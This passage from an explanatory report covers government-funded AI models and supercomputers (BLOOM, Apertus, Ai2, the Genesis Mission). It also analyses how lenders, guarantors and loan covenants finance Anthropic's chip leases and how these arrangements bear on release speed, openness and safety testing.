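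## AI models and computers paid for by governments

Governments collect far more money than any charity, but in Europe and the United States they have mostly spent their AI budgets on computers that many scientists share. A few public programmes have also trained language models, with much less computing power than the largest models of their time required.

### BLOOM and Apertus

In 2022 a group of more than 1,000 researchers, coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained a language model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris. French research agencies gave them computing time worth about €3 million. Training used 384 Nvidia chips for 117 days, or about 1.1 million chip-hours. Most of the researchers were volunteers whose universities or companies paid their salaries, so BLOOM's total cost was higher than the grant.

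Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025, was much larger. The team trained it on the public supercomputer Alps in Lugano, using up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 chips at once. The research programme behind it received more than 20 million Swiss francs in public funds, in addition to the computing time.

Training a model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. The number of parameters and tokens can therefore be used to estimate roughly how far a model's training computation is from that of frontier models.

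| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations, in units of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 0.4 |
| Google's PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025) | – | – | About 500, by Epoch AI's estimate |

Apertus took about 16 times as much computing to train as BLOOM, but the largest company models went from using about 6 times as much computing as BLOOM to about 80 times as much as Apertus. BLOOM had about as many parameters as GPT-3, which OpenAI had described two years earlier. The Swiss team compared Apertus with models Meta had released in 2024.

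The BLOOM group published the weights, code and training logs, but not all of the data, and its licence forbade some harmful uses. The Apertus team published the weights, code, training recipe and copies of the model saved during training, along with the means to reconstruct the data. The team also left out text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, even when the text was collected before they objected. A company would have had little reason to give up data that its competitors were using.

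### The federal project at Ai2

Ai2 holds a five-year, $152 million grant for scientific models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research, contributes $75 million and Nvidia $77 million. In its announcement, NSF promised a "fully open suite" of models trained on scientific data and literature, and named materials science and predicting protein function as early uses. Research teams at four universities share the money.

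The award came in August 2025, and Ai2 started using the new computers in 2026. According to GeekWire, the computers are outside Austin, Texas, and use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, and a private company, Cirrascale, manages them. Work under the grant has produced a more efficient design for Ai2's language models and a model that can interpret video.

The whole grant would cover about 15% of a billion-dollar training run, and it also has to pay for five years of research. Only half of the money is public, and that half comes from an NSF programme for projects too big for an ordinary research grant but smaller than a national facility. Nvidia provides the rest and has its own reason to do so, since researchers who build on Ai2's models are likely to keep using the kind of chips it sells.

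### Shared computers in America, Europe and Britain

The National AI Research Resource was meant to give American academics the computers and data that companies have. In January 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. A year later the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a pilot that offered time on existing government computers and used donations from companies, including $30 million in computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. In 2025 NSF offered up to $35 million for a permanent operations centre, a little over 1% of the $2.6 billion recommended.

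The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers jointly. By October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories", public computing centres whose staff help companies and researchers train and use models. Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and cost about €500 million, including several years of operation. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. Public money would cover about a third of the capital cost and private investors the rest. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025. It planned to open the formal call by the end of that year, but postponed it until 2026.

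Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, which cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. It revived the largest item, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, the following June.

### Why small allocations do not add up to a frontier run

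Researchers apply for time on these computers in chip-hours. Reviewers judge the project's merit and whether the computer suits it, and successful applicants usually have to use their quota within a year. Scheduling software then puts each job in a queue with everyone else's. It commonly stops a job after a day or two, so a long training run has to save its progress and rejoin the queue. One application route for companies at Europe's AI factories offers up to 50,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to run 23 chips continuously.

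If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, a billion-dollar training run takes 400 million chip-hours, or 8,000 quotas of 50,000 chip-hours each. A developer could not simply pool the quotas, because they would be on different machines in different months. During training, thousands of chips have to exchange results many times a minute, so they must all run at the same time on one very fast network.

A ministry could give a whole computer to a single project instead. Three of Europe's largest public machines use the same model of Nvidia chip, which makes them easy to compare:

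| Computer | Chips | Time to supply 400 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 1.9 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 4.2 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 8.4 years |

Even on JUPITER, training would take almost two years with no other users, and the model would be out of date when it was finished. These times cover only the final run, and the experiments behind it would need several times as much computing time again.

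The rules for sharing a machine can change, however. The Swiss centre gave the Apertus team more than a third of Alps at once, and the French agencies reserved part of Jean Zay for BLOOM for almost four months. A government that wanted a stronger model could give one project an even larger share of its computing time without buying more chips, but hundreds of other projects would have to wait.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

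The Genesis Mission is the US Department of Energy's programme to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. President Trump launched it in November 2025 by an executive order that the American Institute of Physics described as committing no funding. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which grew out of the Manhattan Project, and officials have compared Genesis to that project. The department has listed 26 challenges for Genesis, and *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, objects that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26".

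The best-known figure for its budget, $5 billion, is the sum of pledges from about 20 federal agencies. UIDP, an association of universities and companies, reported in its *3-Minute Read* (2026) that these pledges include future funding calls, datasets and the use of facilities. The Department of Defense, for example, expected to commit over $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027, for which Congress had not yet passed a budget. The $5 billion figure was announced on July 22, 2026, the day the department named its first 278 projects. Those projects share only about $300 million, although Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, described the $5 billion as going to research "across 278 projects". AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported that the largest award, $60 million over three years for AI in nuclear energy, was about a fifth of the $300 million.

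| Date | Awards by the Department of Energy | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Data, cloud computing and scientific models, largely at the national laboratories | $320 million |
| July 2026 | 278 projects | About $300 million |
| October 2026 | 12 larger projects | $159 million |

The three rounds total about $780 million, less than the cost of one billion-dollar training run, and the department has divided the money among hundreds of teams. Six more small awards in October brought the number of projects to 297.

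In October, 11 companies pledged about three times as much, $2.4 billion, in AI tools and computing credits rather than cash. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists pledges of $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, with Anthropic and Google also contributing. A credit costs a company less than its face value. If OpenAI spent 40 cents on computing for every dollar it charged, its $200 million pledge would cost it $80 million, or less if some of its chips would otherwise have been idle. The gifts may also bring in customers, since scientists who build their methods around one company's model will probably want to keep using it.

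### Whether Genesis trains a frontier model

Some of the money pays for training. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that the first awards included $30 million to Argonne National Laboratory for a consortium that develops AI models. FedScoop quoted the programme's director, Darío Gil, as saying that the laboratories' decades of data would go into "a new generation" of models. IFP concluded that general language models would not be enough for many of the 26 challenges, so scientists would need to train specialised ones.

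The Genesis Mission awards fund models for particular sciences. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) describes projects that include a simulation of an experimental fusion reactor, a larger database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators, although it calls the technology "Super Intelligence". The awards are also too small to fund a frontier run. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) puts the small awards at $500,000 to $750,000 and the large ones at $6–15 million over three years. The largest would pay for 1.5% of a billion-dollar run.

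For general-purpose AI, Genesis mostly gives scientists access to private companies' models. In *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), the Department of Energy promises the winning teams AI models and software from industry partners and time on the national laboratories' computers.

The Department of Energy's next computers might be large enough for a single frontier training run. The department's timeline (Department of Energy, 2026) lists Solstice, a partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, which Nvidia has said will have 100,000 of its Blackwell chips. Three months on the whole machine would supply 216 million chip-hours, and each Blackwell chip does at least twice the work of a chip in JUPITER. But a laboratory would need many such periods for its experiments, and private partners that help pay for a machine will expect to use it themselves.

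Congress has been reluctant to pay for more. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for 2027 to fund a new AI and quantum office in the department, including new supercomputers. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers had rejected the request and that a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. The department was meanwhile operating at the previous year's funding level under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the programme.

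### The dispute over diverted research funds

Many physicists think that Genesis is taking money from their work. In March 2026 the Department of Energy said it would merge its particle and nuclear physics programmes. All the physicists Adrian Cho interviewed for Science magazine expected their programmes to be squeezed to help pay for Genesis, according to *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (2026). One of them, Young-Kee Kim, also pointed to a simpler reason for the merger, the department's loss of many staff. Cho had already reported fears that the department's Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences, would shrink as new offices took over parts of its work.

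The budget request for 2027 supports their suspicion. The Department of Energy asked for $7.14 billion for its Office of Science, $1.1 billion (13%) less than in 2026, while naming AI as a primary focus. AIP reported that the deepest cut would fall on biological and environmental research, where part of the remaining work would shift to "harnessing AI". The White House also proposed cutting NSF from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that federal research funding would decline in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

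Gil "pushed back" on reports that his office was diverting research funds, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy can also point to its call for proposals in fields from nuclear physics to fusion, announced in *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026). However, the department issues this call every year, so it does not show that basic research has kept its share of funding.

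IFP found that most of the early Genesis funding came from the department's regular yearly budget, and only some from an extra $265 million that Congress had provided for AI in science and nuclear security. Unless Congress raises the total, regular budget money spent on Genesis leaves less for other programmes. Some of the Genesis money still reaches the same people, since the October awards include a particle physics project at MIT and one on accelerators at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Physicists who use AI may therefore lose little, while those whose experiments have no use for it could lose a lot. The size of any loss depends on what Congress passes, because the request is only a proposal.

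### Publication, delays and safety testing

Public money led to full publication when the funder or the team made openness a purpose of the project, as with Apertus and the Ai2 grant, but it doesn't do so automatically. Companies can use Europe's AI factories to develop products, and in the Genesis Mission, credits from OpenAI or Anthropic let users query a model whose weights remain private. IFP lists open weights as one way a new Genesis model could be worth building, but also recommends systems that would let partners keep sensitive data and intellectual property separate.

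Procurement makes public projects slow to start. The British government announced Isambard-AI in September 2023 and the full machine opened in July 2025, which was quick for a public supercomputer. At the growth rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the cost of a frontier run rises almost fivefold in those 22 months. A company can rent chips while it waits for its own data centre, as Anthropic has done at higher prices. Public laboratories could rent too, but they would need a budget for operating costs, and governments have tended to spend AI money on buying machines.

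These delays come before training, so they leave no extra time for testing the finished model. The Apertus team had no revenue to protect and no investors waiting, so it could have tested for as long as it liked within its allotted computing time. It is hard to say whether it did more safety work than a company would have, because its best-documented precautions concern copyright and privacy in the training data. The model whose weights it released was also far from the frontier, so a missed danger would probably matter less.

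When scientists use a private model through Genesis, the company that trained it has already paid for whatever safety testing it received. The government benefits from that testing for free but has to accept the company's judgement about when it is finished. Governments can also pay for their own tests, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, which has priority access to the country's public AI computers. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been less stable. AIP reported in July 2026 that the center's director had resigned three months after taking the job.

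### Access and skills as the goal

Supporters can answer that these programmes were never trying to reach the frontier. When NSF announced the Ai2 grant, it argued that building and studying powerful models had become too expensive for universities, which limited the questions academics could ask. Fully open models address that problem even if they are weaker, because researchers can examine the training data and repeat the training with one thing changed, which they could not do with credits for OpenAI's models.

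According to Liu, Gil wants Genesis to do more than award grants and hopes it will teach tens of thousands of researchers to work with AI. Liu also cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who thinks the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy will have the advantage, whichever country builds the best model. On this view, a government that spent $1 billion on one training run would duplicate companies' work while old nuclear records and data on the electricity grid went unused. IFP largely agrees, since industry spends so much more on computing, and suggests that the department might do better to coordinate others' work and reduce their risks than to lead on its own.

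That case is strong for most scientists, who need a good tool and do not care who made it. It is weaker for people who study how frontier models go wrong. They can run experiments on Apertus or Olmo, but some dangerous abilities appear only in stronger models, whose weights and training data the companies control. A company can withdraw access to its models, and its terms of use may forbid some kinds of testing. Whether skills have spread is also harder to check than a benchmark score. IFP wanted the department to choose fewer challenges and set measurable targets, like its existing nuclear energy target of building reactors in half the time and cutting their operating costs by more than half.

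## Borrowing to pay for AI computing: the loan terms

Private lenders have committed $34.5 billion to buy chips for Anthropic alone. That is about 44 times the total of the Department of Energy's three rounds of Genesis awards, which come to about $780 million. In August 2026, Epoch AI examined how the deal works to test whether a shortage of money will soon hold back AI computing.

### One lease and three kinds of lender

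In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was under $9 billion, so it could not buy the equipment outright and arranged to rent it. For the chips, this takes four steps:

1. Anthropic commits to lease more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company set up for one transaction), borrows from investors on the strength of that lease.
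3. The vehicle buys the chips in racks as they arrive, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year.
4. Anthropic pays rent, which the vehicle uses to pay interest and repay the investors.

Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, with Blackstone and several global banks. The lenders pay out in stages so that the debt never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. Epoch AI expected them to have lent about $24 billion by summer 2027.

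The debt is divided into three tranches, which differ in interest rate and in the order they are repaid. Broadcom, which produces the chips with Google, backstops the two safer tranches, promising to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
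| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and anything left goes to the B lenders. If the sale doesn't fully repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with the whole $34.5 billion outstanding, including $30 billion owed to the A1 and A2 lenders. If the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the A1 and A2 lenders the remaining $10 billion, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion.

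The gap between 8.5% and 5.75% is a rough measure of what Broadcom's backstop is worth. Epoch AI treats it as an upper limit, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. If Treasury yields are around 4%, the three rates average about 6%, and borrowing the whole sum at the B rate would cost almost $0.9 billion more in the first full year. According to The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 billion chip financing deal for Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times, the vehicle raised some equity as well as debt.

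### Borrowing for the buildings

Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $10.6 million per megawatt. They will rent the buildings to Fluidstack, a data-centre operator, which will supply them to Anthropic. Investors lent this money before the buildings existed, so they also took the risk that construction would run late.

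TeraWulf, the developer of the Lake Mariner site, borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to fund the completion of the buildings. Fluidstack has a ten-year lease and starts paying rent on each building when it is ready. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In exchange, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

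The chip leases run for five years and the building lease for ten, so the building's lenders need Anthropic, or somebody else, to install a second generation of chips. The longest contracts are for power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements last 20 years and require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

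Very little of this appears as Anthropic's own equipment spending. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, while the leases it had signed but not yet started grew from about $50 billion to $321 billion. Comparing its ordinary borrowing with its value would therefore badly understate what it owes.

### How a lease becomes a revenue deadline

Repaying $34.5 billion in equal instalments over five years at 6% takes about $8.2 billion a year, or about $6.2 billion if the lenders expected to recover a third of the debt by selling the racks at the end. These figures are illustrations, not Anthropic's actual rent.

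When Anthropic announced the buildout, $8.2 billion was more than nine-tenths of its annualised revenue. By May 2026, when annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, it was about a sixth, and at the third-quarter rate it was about an eighth. The plan depended on Anthropic's sales growing several times over in less than two years. They did, but the lenders and Broadcom had to commit before they could be sure of it.

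A fixed payment does not by itself give a laboratory a reason to hurry, because it owes the same rent whether or not it spends an extra month on tests. The rent becomes a reason to hurry when losing a month of sales could leave the laboratory unable to pay. Anthropic seems far from that point. Mowshowitz (2026) counts $131 billion on hand in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would cover the illustrative payments for 16 years. A laboratory with the same lease, $9 billion of revenue and no reserves could be unable to pay if a delay reduced its sales.

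The chip lease is one of many commitments. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's minimum payments for cloud computing at $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's $110 billion and Microsoft's $44.9 billion, and the money falls due only as the companies deliver the capacity. Many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The same article puts Anthropic's revenue under contract but not yet earned at about $10.8 billion in June 2026, or about 4% of what it has promised the three cloud companies. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it "must grow [its] customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

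*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. Such targets give a company a clearer reason to hurry than rent does, because missing one can cost it new funding even when it could easily pay its bills. Amazon's investment in OpenAI has a similar condition.

Broadcom has also agreed to let Anthropic defer chip rent by borrowing. Under a contract effective from March 31, 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%.

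### Collateral, tenants and guarantors

Lenders to the chip vehicle have three possible sources of repayment: the racks, Anthropic's revenue and Broadcom's promise. The racks alone are probably not enough. If they were worth $34.5 billion when new and lost 28% of their value each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, they would be worth less than the remaining debt for about the first three years.

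| Years after purchase | Debt left, in billions | Value of the racks, in billions | Shortfall, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $34.5 | $34.5 | – |
| 1 | $28.4 | $24.8 | $3.5 |
| 2 | $21.9 | $17.9 | $4.0 |
| 3 | $15.0 | $12.9 | $2.1 |
| 4 | $7.7 | $9.3 | – |

The equity in the vehicle would absorb some of this shortfall, but a forced sale would probably increase it. Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls or a rival makes its models obsolete. If demand falls, other laboratories will want fewer chips too, and the racks will sell for much less than the prices in the table.

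Broadcom's promise covers that risk for most of the lenders. Its shareholders would bear the cost, just as Google's would for its support of the buildings. Anthropic's rent also depends on equity. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion, and without that it would have had no reserves to reassure a landlord. The lenders provided nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings, but shareholders of at least three companies would take losses before most lenders did.

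A charity or public laboratory would struggle to borrow this way. Lenders would still accept the chips as collateral, but the borrower might have no revenue to pay rent from, so someone else would have to guarantee the rent. A chipmaker might do so for any customer large enough, but it would expect to be paid. A donor or government would therefore have to promise several years of funding in advance, as CERN's member states did when the European Investment Bank lent to CERN.

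Broadcom's position is unusual because it sells the chips, lends Anthropic the money to lease them and guarantees the debt. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warns of potential conflicts of interest in its filing. For example, if Anthropic switched to another company's chips, its lender would lose a customer.

### The debt market at the end of 2026

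The method has spread quickly. In October 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a $30 billion deal for a data centre in Louisiana. A deal of that size would have had no precedent five years earlier, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a second vehicle for Anthropic's chips, almost twice as large as the one Epoch AI studied. Broadcom again supports the debt that is repaid first, and Blackstone provides the committed part of the debt behind it.

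AI-related borrowing in 2026 had reached $599 billion by late November, according to a market estimate in EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). The article also reports a US Federal Reserve measure that had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The two measures use different definitions, and each leaves out some loans.

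Bonds sold by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle account for $228–296 billion of the year's borrowing, according to another estimate. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) lists about $99 billion for Amazon and $80 billion for Alphabet, including bonds in foreign currencies. These companies repay from all their income, so their bondholders depend much less on the success of any one AI model than a lender to Anthropic's chip vehicle does. The companies also borrow for longer. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in November Meta sold bonds that pay 6.4% a year and come due in 2065, long after the chips they help to buy will have become useless.

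Even Alphabet and Meta have not relied on debt alone. Rijo reports that Alphabet raised $84.75 billion in equity and stopped buying back its own shares, and that Meta sold $37.5 billion of new shares. Lenders are willing to lend more when shareholders have put in more money, because shareholders take losses first.

The bonds are only part of what companies have promised. The Federal Reserve counts more than $1 trillion in leases that have yet to begin and more than $2 trillion in guarantees and other contracts. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies could owe just over $4 trillion in all. It warns that it can be hard to tell who bears the risk when deals use special purpose vehicles or when the same firms invest in, buy from and supply one another. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom would lose a customer and have to pay its lenders in the same month.

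### Signs of strain

Lenders have become more cautious. In March 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed $8.5 billion at 2.25 points above a benchmark interest rate, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Secures $8.5B for AI Cloud Expansion*. The lenders can claim the chips and a customer's contract to use them, and Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) identified the customer as Meta. Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026) reported that at the end of November CoreWeave was offering 3.25 points above the benchmark on a $4.3 billion loan that also depends on Meta. The extra point would cost $43 million a year. The two loans may differ in other ways, so lenders' caution may not explain all of the increase.

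Volta, a young start-up, had a harder time borrowing. In 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with about $10 billion of computing over six years from a hydroelectric site in Norway. Volta had raised only $300 million from investors, and J.P. Morgan backed the agreement with a $1.3 billion letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay (Park, *Anthropic Locks In $10B European Compute Bet With a Seven-Month-Old Startup*). Volta rents the site for sixteen years (Stanciuc 2026, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*), so Anthropic's contract covers little more than a third of the lease. When the banks marketed $5 billion of Volta's debt in October, they had to offer high interest rates and a provision linked to credit ratings. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026, *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*) took these terms as a sign that lenders were nervous.

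Brill, who manages bonds at the investment firm Invesco, says that investors now want faster repayment, finished buildings instead of building sites, stronger leases and more collateral. Oracle has had to pay more to borrow as investors worried about its spending. But investors still ordered a record €53 billion of Meta's November euro bonds, almost six times the amount on sale.

Epoch AI concluded in August that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Events since then mostly support that view for the largest laboratories, because Broadcom's second vehicle arrived within three months. But the conclusion depends on a few strong companies continuing to sign guarantees. Broadcom has promised up to $29 billion for the first vehicle and support for most of the second, in addition to the $42 billion of notes, although some of these arrangements may overlap. A guarantor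 may decide it has promised enough to one customer while lenders still have plenty of money to lend.

Anthropic's own creditworthiness could eventually replace the guarantees. In December, TeraWulf planned to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more because they are riskier, to build Anthropic a data centre in Kentucky. *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will back the rent only until Anthropic earns an investment-grade credit rating. The leases last 20 years, so an early upgrade would leave the bondholders relying on Anthropic alone for most of that time.

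### Asking the government to guarantee the debt

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". After critics attacked the idea online, Friar said she had meant that industry and government should each play their part in building industrial capacity. Sam Altman then wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

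A government guarantee would make borrowing cheaper without immediate public spending, and a government may value extra computing capacity for defence or science more than a private lender does. The main objection is that taxpayers would bear the losses while shareholders kept the gains. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares the idea with the first American transcontinental railway. From 1862 the government gave the railway companies land and lent them money for 30 years, and the companies issued their own bonds against the same assets. They charged high prices in towns that no other railway served, until Congress created a regulator in 1887. Brookings concludes that any public support for AI computing should require companies to offer that computing to everyone on fair terms.

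Guarantees can also encourage the gamble in the risk-shifting model. The hypothetical laboratory from the economic models can release at once (a 70% chance of $30 billion) or test first (a 95% chance of $24 billion). With a federal guarantee, lenders would advance $10 billion and ask for only $10 billion back, ignoring interest. The owners would then expect 0.7 × (30 − 10) = $14 billion from releasing at once and 0.95 × (24 − 10) = $13.3 billion from testing first. They would skip the tests, and taxpayers would lose $3 billion on average.

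The government could prevent this by guaranteeing the loan only if an outside body tested the model. The owners would still expect $13.3 billion, compared with $11 billion if they borrowed without a guarantee and lenders anticipated the gamble. The taxpayers' average loss would fall to $0.5 billion. Requiring the laboratory to publish its weights in return for the guarantee would not be enough to make it publish if publication cut the model's value by $9 billion, as in the earlier example, because the guarantee is worth only about $3 billion to the owners.

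A private guarantor could set similar conditions, but it has less reason to. Broadcom and Google support these loans because they profit when laboratories use more chips, and they would not have to pay for harm to the public unless it also stopped the rent payments.

### Nuclear power stations nobody finished

Lenders have relied before on promises to pay for unused capacity. In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in Washington State, began building five nuclear power stations at once. Its total cost estimate rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion by 1981, while demand for electricity grew much more slowly than it had forecast.

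The group sold $2.25 billion of bonds to pay for the fourth and fifth stations. Eighty-eight utilities, many of them serving small towns, had agreed to pay for the stations whether or not they ever produced electricity, and it seemed they could not back out. The group stopped work on both stations in January 1982. The utilities were left with the bill, and their customers revolted against paying for unfinished stations. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that the Washington utilities had never had the legal power to sign the agreements. The group defaulted that summer, in what was then the largest American municipal bond default. Bondholders later recovered about $750 million through lawsuits.

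Investors in the first three stations did much better, although the group finished only one of them. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity in the region, had backed most of that debt and kept paying. Households and businesses bore the cost through their electricity bills. Lenders to failed projects got their money back only when they had a strong guarantor rather than just the customers' promises.

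Anthropic's obligations to pay for unused capacity resemble those of the 88 utilities, but Anthropic is far richer, and nobody has suggested that its contracts exceed its legal powers. Chips also arrive much sooner than a nuclear station, so forecasts have less time to go wrong, and a finished rack has some resale value while a half-built reactor has almost none. The 20-year power contracts are closer to the utilities' obligations. Global Data Center Hub argues that a gas plant built to supply Anthropic would have no financial support other than the tenant's ability to keep paying for two decades.

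### What the terms do to speed, openness and safety

The loans probably add some pressure to release models quickly, though not much on Anthropic at present. Fixed rent and revenue targets are reasons to sell early, but five-year terms, payment in notes instead of cash and large reserves let the company wait. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Competition would be enough to explain that, so it is hard to say how much the debt contributes. The pressure would be much stronger on a smaller laboratory with the same obligations, and the link between debt and workplace injuries suggests that it would also cut back on safety.

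How much borrowing discourages a company from publishing its model weights depends on where it gets the money for its payments. Anthropic pays its rent from sales of access to its models, and publishing the weights would give its customers a way to stop paying. Meta can repay bonds from advertising, so its debts leave it freer to give a model away. The lenders have a claim on the racks and the rent, so publication would not destroy their collateral, but they would have good reason to object if it endangered the tenant's income.

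Epoch AI's account of the loans doesn't include safety spending, and neither do the protections that Brill says investors now want. Lending against chips may even make lenders care less about careful testing. A bank that lends directly to a laboratory loses its money if a released model causes a scandal that ruins the laboratory. If the bank instead lends to a vehicle that owns the chips the laboratory uses, it can rent or sell the chips to a rival, and a guarantor covers much of the remaining loss.

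The leases could help safety research because a laboratory has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so running extra tests on idle ones costs almost nothing more. But Anthropic says it has consistently had too little computing to meet demand, so for now every chip it gives to safety work is one it could have used to serve customers or train models.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published. Companies are allowed to redact information that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. According to Rijo, the missing items include the price of each group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and the amounts of capacity tied to Amazon's. Without the revenue targets, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is likely to meet them easily or would have to bring a release forward.

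Other terms are scattered across different companies' disclosures. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) found that the first chip vehicle's debt was disclosed piecemeal in the filings of four other companies. A reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and identified eighteen relationships, only four of which are named in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. The prospectus doesn't mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

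Of a loan's terms, the covenants would matter most for release decisions. Suppose a lender can demand its money back if quarterly revenue falls below $15 billion. A laboratory earning $16 billion a quarter could pay its rent comfortably, but if a delay for testing reduced its sales by 10%, revenue would fall to $14.4 billion and the lender could demand repayment. A clause that treated a voluntary pause, or a regulator's order to withdraw a model, as a default would have a similar effect. A covenant could instead require tests or forbid a release that an outside assessor had rejected. Lenders have some reason to want such a clause when a laboratory's survival is their main security. A regulator could check for covenants that affect releases by asking laboratories for any loan term that depends on revenue, release dates or withdrawing a model, without making the prices public.

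## Comparing AI developers on release speed, openness and safety spending

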